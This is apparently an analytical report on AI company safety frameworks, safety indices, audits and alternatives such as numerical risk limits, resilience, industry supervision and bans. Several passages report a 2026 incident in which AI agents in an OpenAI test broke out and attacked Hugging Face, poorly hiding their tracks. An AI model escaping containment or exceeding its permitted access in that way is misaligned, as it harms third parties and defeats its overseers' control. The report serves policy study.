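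Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits in their method. They checked whether a framework contains a process without assessing the quality of that process, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set far too high. They also assumed that companies would keep their promises. Some of the scoring required judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. G42 may deserve its score, since the same people would naturally write a framework that met their own criteria, but its case shows that a developer can raise its score by learning what the scorers look for.

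Scores also depend on what the assessor measures. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, whereas the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. AI Lab Watch counts research and other practices, while Stelling and colleagues count only the commitments in a company's framework.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) also covers more than documents. The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including tests carried out, whistleblower protection, past incidents and military use. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

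| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 (C) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 (D) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | 1.12 (D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | 0.98 (D−) |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 (D) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 (D) |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not graded |

The December figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic's score hardly changed between the two editions, although in that time the company dropped its commitment to pause and the reviewers criticised it for doing so. An average over so many subjects can hide a change that a reader might consider decisive, much as the health index hid the United States' score of zero for public confidence.

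The institute grades companies partly on whether they answered its questionnaire and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the questionnaire. They are four of the five lowest-graded companies, and their grades may reflect poor practices, poor disclosure or both.

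The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and rated OpenAI highest for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its use of outside testers. Less than six weeks after that cutoff, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face. The risk assessment grade reflected how much OpenAI tested, so a reader who relied on it would not have learned how well OpenAI contained its tests. One incident cannot validate or discredit an index, but in this case the D+ for existential safety, the area that includes internal monitoring, was a better guide.

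### Scoring national readiness for AI

The nearest AI equivalent of the health index is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, using public information up to the end of August. Most countries did fairly well on institutions, such as having a responsible body, but worse on testing models, checking compliance and holding developers to account. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near-misses.

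This result fits the confusion of the summer, when California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. But the assessment has the same limitation as the health index. It defines readiness as arrangements that outsiders can verify, so a country gets credit for a reporting system nobody uses but not for an effective one it keeps secret. The assessment also excludes military AI, and its results are not meant to be treated as a ranking.

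All of these scores grade documents or practices, and none measures disasters avoided. Researchers could at least compare the health index with countries' outcomes in a pandemic that struck almost all of them. No comparable event has tested the AI scores, and even a series of incidents might reveal little about their validity because they cover so few companies. To be statistically significant at the usual level, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in a sample of 183 countries, but about 0.67 in a sample of nine companies.

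### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called the plans that organisations write for disasters they cannot control "fantasy documents". These plans serve mainly to persuade regulators, the public and often the planners themselves that somebody is in charge.

One of Clarke's cases is the 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska. The oil companies had a detailed plan for recovering oil from a very large spill, although nobody had ever recovered more than a small part of one from open water. Under the plan, equipment was to reach the ship within five hours. The barge meant to carry it was out of service and unloaded, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. Clarke also examined American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war, which assumed that millions of people would leave in an orderly way and find food and shelter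 in small towns.

Clarke thought the planners, rather than simply lying, treated events they had never experienced as larger versions of familiar ones. They treated a huge spill as many small spills, and a nuclear war as a severe natural disaster. His argument is a warning about all-hazards planning, which depends on such resemblances. The resemblances are often real, but somebody has to check that they still hold at the larger scale.

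Organisations are most tempted to write a fantasy document when they need a plan to get permission for something else. The laws of California, New York and the European Union now put AI developers in a similar position. The sections of their documents on loss of control are the most likely to contain fantasy. Stelling and colleagues found that in these sections companies mostly describe research they hope to do, not safeguards they have. A framework that admits this is honest but incomplete. It becomes a fantasy document if it presents the research as a safeguard and the company proceeds as if the problem were solved.

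Clarke's idea has a weakness as a test, because it is easy to call a plan a fantasy after it has failed. A reader can avoid hindsight by asking beforehand whether anyone has done what the plan promises on a similar scale. A plan written for show can still be useful, since critics can hold the people who wrote it to its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's law a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is a small sum for the largest companies, but the public finding of a violation might do them more harm.

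### When nothing happens

Successful preparation is hard to measure because the failures it prevents never happen. In the late 1990s, programmers around the world repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. Defenders of the work replied that the repairs had prevented the failures. Sceptics had stronger evidence in countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, which also had few problems. That comparison is imperfect, because those countries relied less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

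A plan that did nothing can also seem effective when no disaster follows. No swine flu pandemic followed the American vaccination campaign of 1976, but the virus had stopped spreading months before anybody received the vaccine.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little a quiet period proves. Suppose that AI would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 2 per cent a year, and that a good framework would halve this to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then

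0.98¹⁰ = 0.82 without the framework, and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 with it.

Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the framework worked or did nothing should, after ten quiet years, put the chance that it worked at

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.82) = 0.52, or 52 per cent.

A decade without a catastrophe has barely changed the estimated probability that the framework is good. A catastrophe in that time would be stronger evidence, but it would lower the estimate only to about one in three, because even a good framework would leave a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

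Catastrophes are too rare to learn from, so an organisation has to measure smaller events that happen more often. For example, OpenAI could try to shorten the time between a first warning and an effective alarm, which was about eight weeks in the Hugging Face incident. It could also plant a harmless imitation of an attack in its own systems, without telling the people on duty, and time their response.

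These measures can also mislead. Staff may become good only at the drills they expect, and a team that catches ten small intrusions may still fail against a large one. Clarke criticised the same extrapolation from small spills to huge ones. Still, a measure that can give a bad result is better evidence than one that can't, so if every drill succeeds, the organisers should make the next one harder.

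### A worked audit

An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by separating a framework's wording, the company's actions, and the effects of those actions. The table separates them for one promise from each of two companies. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model and reports its test results.

| | xAI and Grok 4 | Anthropic and Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework says | xAI will share the results of its evaluations | A model at the biological threshold must have stricter safeguards |
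| What the company did | Released the model in July 2025 without a model card, and published one in August | Applied the safeguards in May 2025, after narrowing the security standard |
| What changed as a result | Nothing visible at the release; outsiders got results about six weeks late | Classifiers began to block dangerous requests, and some other developers later added similar ones |
| What remains unknown | Whether earlier publication would have changed anybody's decision | Whether anyone would have used an unguarded model to make a weapon |

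Stelling and colleagues scored only the first row. They gave xAI 16 per cent, the same as NVIDIA and two points behind Microsoft and Amazon, and mentioned the missing model card as an example of what their method misses. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers the second row, gave xAI an F.

The auditor should also compare successive versions of the framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattack when it came out in July. The final version, published in August, omitted them, so someone who read only that version would find no threshold that the model had crossed.

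The third row is the hardest to fill in because it requires judging what the company would have done without the framework. Launch schedules, budgets and minutes can help. For Anthropic's safeguards, an auditor with access could check whether the work received money and staff only after the policy required it. The auditor could also ask for one decision, such as a delayed release or a cancelled test, that would have been different without the rule. If nobody at the company can name one after several years, the framework has probably only described what the company was going to do anyway.

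## When another approach should replace or supplement preparedness

An auditor can tell whether a framework changed what a company did, but a framework that passes may still be the wrong tool. Preparedness assumes that the dangerous event may happen whatever the planners do, and that nobody can calculate its probability. People who reject one or the other of these assumptions have proposed different methods. Some want developers to prove that their systems meet a numerical safety limit. Others would focus on society's defences, supervise AI companies as a group the way regulators supervise banks, or ban the most dangerous systems.

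### Numerical safety limits

American aviation rules require any failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). A manufacturer cannot demonstrate this by flying, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. If three hydraulic systems each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The assumption of independence can be wrong here too, as it was in 1989, when debris from one engine disabled all three hydraulic systems of a United Airlines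 DC-10.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers should have to meet limits of this kind, especially in military systems and critical infrastructure. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought society, through its elected representatives and regulators, should decide how much risk to tolerate, and engineers should only supply the measurements. For nuclear power he proposed an upper bound equal to the risks people accept in daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. An AI developer would then have to show in a safety case that its system met the limit in a particular use.

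Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety without its limits on risk, which they call "safety revisionism". Nobody can check a promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without a definition of such a catastrophe and a maximum acceptable probability. Stelling and colleagues found the same gap in OpenAI's framework, which they scored zero on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers.

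Engineers grade a protective system by how often it fails when needed. In the table that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, the lowest grade allows failure in 1 to 10 per cent of cases and the highest in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. OpenAI's Astra model would get the lowest grade on its refusals alone, because it failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks.

Defenders of capability thresholds reply that there are no failure data from which to calculate. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and attackers, unlike worn hydraulic pumps, look for ways around safeguards. Established methods also begin by defining what a system is for, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but people can use a general-purpose frontier model for almost anything, and most organisations do not systematically list the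 ways people might misuse their models.

A lack of data is a weak reason not to estimate risks, because the work can reveal weaknesses even when the resulting figure is unreliable. In 1975 the US government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. There had been hardly any accidents to learn from, so the study combined the failure rates of valves and pumps with expert judgement. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the study had also drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which led to that accident.

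Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, propose something similar for AI. They ask experts to estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. The experts give ranges, compare their answers and revise them, and a computer then combines the ranges many thousands of times. With invented single figures, 200 criminal groups that each attack five times a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and do $1 million of damage per success would cause

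200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year.

If an AI model let each group attack eight times and succeed 3 per cent of the time, the damage would rise by $28 million to $48 million. A regulator could compare that increase with a legal limit and later check the forecast against insurance claims, which nobody could do with a statement that a model "significantly" helps attackers.

Murray and colleagues concede that data on harm from AI are too scarce to validate such models properly, and they do not claim that the method works for slow, diffuse harms such as job losses. Cybercrime is the most promising area because attacks are frequent and victims can often count their losses. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks in this area. These diagrams show how the probability of each event depends on the others, so analysts don't have to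 assume that the stages of an attack are independent.

Even a good risk calculation covers only the events that someone thought to include. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls this the central limitation of current risk analysis. It recommends that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group estimate their likelihood and cost, as an insurance underwriter would. So a safety engineer would still need the planner's scenarios.

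Safety engineering should replace a preparedness framework where an AI system has a defined job, such as adjusting the dose from a hospital pump or helping to select military targets. Testers can reproduce the conditions of that job, and a regulator can refuse approval if the developer cannot meet the safety limit. Khlaaf and Myers West note that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. For a general-purpose model, a numerical risk estimate is more useful when published for critics to challenge than as proof of safety.

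### Stronger defences outside the AI company

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risk. Like planners of vital systems, they apply it to society as a whole, whatever the source of harm. Unlike the work under a frontier safety framework, most of this work takes place outside the AI company and does not depend on knowing what the latest model can do.

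The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong. He thought AI's dangers were unusual because they emerge in ways that even developers cannot predict, and concluded that they could justify extraordinary rules to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

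Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Controls on nuclear weapons had all the drawbacks of such measures but were partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect competitors to match a leading model within months. To hold back dangerous abilities for longer, a government would have to license releases, restrict openly available models and perhaps control where researchers could work.

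Kapoor and Narayanan's favourite precedent is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did, and they used the tools to find and fix flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less secure than this suggests, and that teenagers could bring down major websites. For biology, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

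They think the main obstacle to resilience is that legislatures, agencies, hospitals and small firms must act together for years, which the US government is bad at organizing. Britain's unfinished repairs after Exercise Cygnus suggest that the problem is not only American. Restrictions on a few AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.

Defenders of company frameworks can reply that resilience takes time to build, and that holding back a model provides some. Six months may be enough to repair a web browser, but not to replace the ageing computers in every hospital. They can also point to the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests and which better hospital security would not have prevented. But that case also supports the argument for resilience, because Hugging Face's monitoring detected the agents before OpenAI's did.

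The events of 2026 changed Kapoor and Narayanan's position. In September, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and more investment in controlling those agents.

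They also think the incidents support one of their original claims, that dangerous behaviour will be noticeable while it is still clumsy and does little damage. The agents were indeed poor at hiding their tracks, but OpenAI still took about eight weeks to raise an effective alarm, and a warning may be useless if it reaches the wrong people.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference in July that their framework holds with one exception, which is if progress jumps suddenly, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will look for early signs of this. They doubt that it is close because, in their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers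 that leading AI agents produced. They favour a broad set of defences with resilience at the centre.

The two camps are closer than they were in 2025. Most of the money should go to resilience where an attack has to pass through many steps outside the developer's control, or where other companies will soon offer the same ability. Resilience cannot replace a developer's internal rules for accidents that begin inside the company.

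### Supervision of the whole industry

Before 2008, bank regulators mostly examined one bank at a time. Many banks that seemed sound held similar assets and lent to one another, so they got into trouble together. The international Basel III rules then required banks to hold more capital, with extra amounts for the largest banks and in periods of rapid lending. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares today's AI frameworks to the older, bank-by-bank approach. For example, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat several others before any of them has finished its own review.

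Mehta's proposal covers the models that companies use internally. Company staff and outside testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to expert groups with agreed response plans. Mengesha's registry also addresses this lack of coordination, but Mehta adds a running measurement of the industry's accumulated risk. Companies whose failure would affect everyone else would face stricter requirements, and the requirements would tighten for all of them when abilities advanced quickly.

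One of his measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy and R its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level yet seen in the industry. A model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. The higher the score, the more isolation, testing and outside auditing the company would have to provide.

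Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with full access. Suppose that a company's own staff spend 1,000 hours with full access (weight 1) and have an independence of 0.3, while fully independent outsiders spend 500 hours using only the public interface (weight 0.2). The total is

(1,000 × 0.3 × 1) + (500 × 1 × 0.2) = 400.

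Giving the outsiders full access would raise it to 800, so the company would have a reason to let them in.

OpenAI's summer accident shows a weakness in the first formula. The company believed that its agents had no internet access, so it would have reported a reach close to zero, and the score would have been low when the danger was high. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a minimum reach for very capable models, but a small minimum would not have corrected such a large mistake. The scales are also relative, so if every company made its models twice as autonomous, no model's autonomy score would change. Mehta wants to detect this kind of shared build-up, and rising computing power and his separate index of advancing abilities would reveal some of it.

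Banking regulators also have advantages that an AI supervisor would lack. They can express most risks in money, they have studied centuries of crises, and they can order a bank to raise capital. Mehta acknowledges that neither of the US agencies he proposes for the work can demand incident reports, and he suggests starting with a voluntary pilot. Even with their advantages, banking regulators wrote their rules in response to a disaster that earlier rules had failed to prevent.

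This approach can only supplement company frameworks, because the supervisor needs each company's tests and safeguards. It is most valuable if developers share weaknesses, suppliers or competitive pressures. For example, the clauses that let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does can look reasonable in each framework but dangerous when the frameworks are considered together.

### Prohibition

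Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that no plan of this kind can be good enough for the most powerful systems. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, though the three write for themselves. Engineers can say roughly how many people a bridge failure could kill, but leading AI developers speak of possible human extinction and cannot set any such bound.

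Frontier AI development has been compared to crossing a minefield. A careful walker avoids the mines that a detector finds, improves the detector, and also needs some protection from the mines it misses. Collman and colleagues examined five companies' frameworks and found that most tried to avoid detected dangers and a few tried to improve detection, but protection from undetected dangers was largely absent. Covering 99 per cent of possible attacks may give very little protection, because a capable opponent will look for the remaining 1 per cent.

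In their view, a responsible company would publish an estimate of the total risk it creates, including dangers it has not thought of. It would also say how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss something, and how much remaining risk it will accept. They suspect that companies avoid publishing these figures because honest ones would show that the work should stop.

Part of Collman and colleagues' evidence is out of date. They judged OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, and Anthropic now at least explains in its Risk Reports why it thinks its models' benefits justify the risks. Their main complaint still applies to OpenAI's later framework, which scored zero for numerical risk tolerance. The harder problem is that their remedy may not settle anything. If a company published a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction and its critics published 50 per cent, nobody could show from past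 events which was closer to the truth. Publishing the numbers would at least make the disagreement visible, which is much of what Collman and colleagues want.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill has not become law, and in November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

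One of the main objections to a ban, which appears in that article's headline, is the difficulty of defining what it covers. A definition broad enough to stop a dangerous system early may also cover useful products that people already have. A ban would also be hard to enforce. An American law would not bind developers elsewhere, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect any attempt to control the spread of AI to require ever stricter measures. Supporters of a ban can answer that preventing extinction would justify far greater burdens than these, and that countries have restricted dangerous technologies before.

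Prohibition is the better choice if a single mistake would be irreversible, no safe test can reveal the mistake beforehand, and inspectors can recognise a violation in time. Supporters of a ban usually argue that the first two conditions hold, and opponents usually dispute the third. Enforcing a ban would also require much of what preparedness requires. The bill's precursor traits are a kind of capability threshold, so somebody would have to test for them, and governments would need a plan for discovering a forbidden system.

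*Radical Optionality* defends a middle course, arguing that there is a real possibility AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, but that how it will do so is profoundly uncertain. It says governments should therefore build the expertise and institutions to respond to many possible outcomes without yet committing to one policy. A supporter of a ban could accept this as a first step if the institutions had the means to order a halt. The risk is that officials spend so long preparing that a company makes the decision first.

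### The political objection

Critics say that preparedness takes a dangerous development as given and limits discussion to how to manage it. An if-then commitment, for example, applies only after a company has chosen to develop a system, whereas a ban would put the question of whether to build it before a legislature. Opponents of nuclear weapons similarly argued that American civil defence plans for evacuation made nuclear war seem survivable and therefore more acceptable.

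Anthropic's reasoning gives the critics some support. When the company dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that competitors would carry on regardless. Each developer can say the same about the others, so they can all call continued development inevitable even though they are the ones doing it.

The critics also object to who makes the decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West note that Starr saw signs of autocracy in a society that let technical experts decide how much risk the public should bear. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, the chief executive makes or shares that decision. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that technology company leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

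Planning may also make uncertain claims more believable. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of "if and then" reasoning, in which a writer begins with "if machines escaped our control" and ends by demanding action as though machines will escape. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that discussed the power of large technology companies or who owns the infrastructure AI runs on. But they searched for papers in September 2024, before most of the current evidence existed, and much of the technical work on AI safety appears outside the journals they covered.

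*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text each from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. It concludes that all three camps treat AI's path as fixed and so narrow the choices that governments consider. The paper's own analysis partly contradicts this. MIRI calls for an international halt and DAIR insists that communities can refuse harmful systems, and both positions assume that the path can change.

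The objection is strongest against a company that uses its framework to argue that it should be left alone. It is weaker against planning itself, because a company would probably not stop building a model just because officials refused to plan for it. Outsiders have also sometimes used frameworks to oppose a company, as when critics quoted Anthropic's earlier promises back to it.

### Lazar's defence of anticipation

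The philosopher Seth Lazar defends the study of future AI systems in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He thinks it is especially worthwhile when technology is advancing quickly, discoveries can soon reach the public, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can still influence them. He argues that AI meets all four conditions, but acknowledges that how soon discoveries can reach the public is contentious. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations usually take a long time to adopt a new technology. Lazar replies that a company can send a new model to millions of people in an ordinary software update.

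To keep such work grounded, Lazar limits it to a "technological horizon", the futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI systems and institutions. He asks what a particular ability would make more likely if somebody developed it, rather than trying to predict what will happen overall. For instance, if AI agents could do most of what a person does on a computer, and a few large platforms controlled those agents, the platforms would probably become more powerful. Other forces might prevent that, and knowing about the danger early gives people a chance to strengthen them.

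Lazar argues that making a conditional statement of this kind is neither advertising AI nor declaring its progress inevitable. He also rejects the claim that attention to future dangers must reduce attention to present ones. Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments support him on this second point with regard to public opinion.

Lazar's example of success is algorithmic discrimination. Researchers warned early that automated decisions could be biased against minorities and proposed ways to reduce the bias. Lazar believes that these timely warnings made the actual harm smaller than the research might have led people to fear. That is plausible, but as hard to prove as the value of the Y2K software repairs.

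Lazar is less sure whether anyone can usefully anticipate AI that would transform every part of society. He suspects it is possible, because such AI may well resemble today's systems and come from today's companies. Someone who expects a completely new kind of system, or a very different world, should conclude that useful anticipation is impossible.

This is a good answer to the complaint that planners should not discuss future systems at all. It also gives drafters a practical rule, which is to keep the "if" in every scenario and state what evidence would show that the condition had been met. The condition has already been met for AI agents that break out of a test and attack another company. Lazar's argument does not show that AI companies should be the ones to act on such scenarios. He shares some of the critics' concern, and warns that a company could build a superintelligence that was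 perfectly safe but still took control of public life away from citizens.

### Disagreements about facts and about authority

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that people with contradictory worldviews can each find their own self-evident. The response to the Hugging Face break-in was an example. Kapoor and Narayanan report that many AI safety researchers took the break-in as a sign that models were becoming harder to align with human intentions, while many security specialists saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. Further evidence can help with that dispute, since agents still escaping from well-secured tests would show that the security specialists' explanation is incomplete.

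Other disputes would continue even if everybody agreed on the evidence. The table separates the two parts of each.

| Dispute | Evidence that would help | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone calculate the risk from an AI model? | Whether forecasts of damage from AI-assisted cybercrime prove accurate | How much damage or how many deaths are tolerable |
| Can society's defences keep up? | Whether hospitals and utilities repair flaws before openly available models can exploit them | Who should pay for the repairs |
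| Does risk build up across companies? | Whether one trick defeats several companies' safeguards | Whether a government may slow down a company whose own models pass every test |
| Would a ban work? | Whether inspectors could find a hidden training run | Whether to give up the benefits, and who may decide that for everyone |
| Will AI soon improve itself rapidly? | Whether AI systems can do original research without help | Whether a company may try to build such a system without public permission |

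Suppose two people agree that a project has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody and a 99 per cent chance of curing most diseases. One is seriously ill and wants it to go ahead, while the other has young children and does not. No laboratory test could show which of them is right, and the developer's expertise gives it no special claim to choose between them.

A company knows its own model best, so it has a good claim to decide how to test it, but a much weaker claim to set the level of risk for people who never agreed to bear it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments partly accepted this when they agreed to give trusted outsiders a say in their thresholds. A framework could go further by listing, next to each threshold, who chose it, which of the people exposed to the risk had a say, and which public body could overrule the choice.
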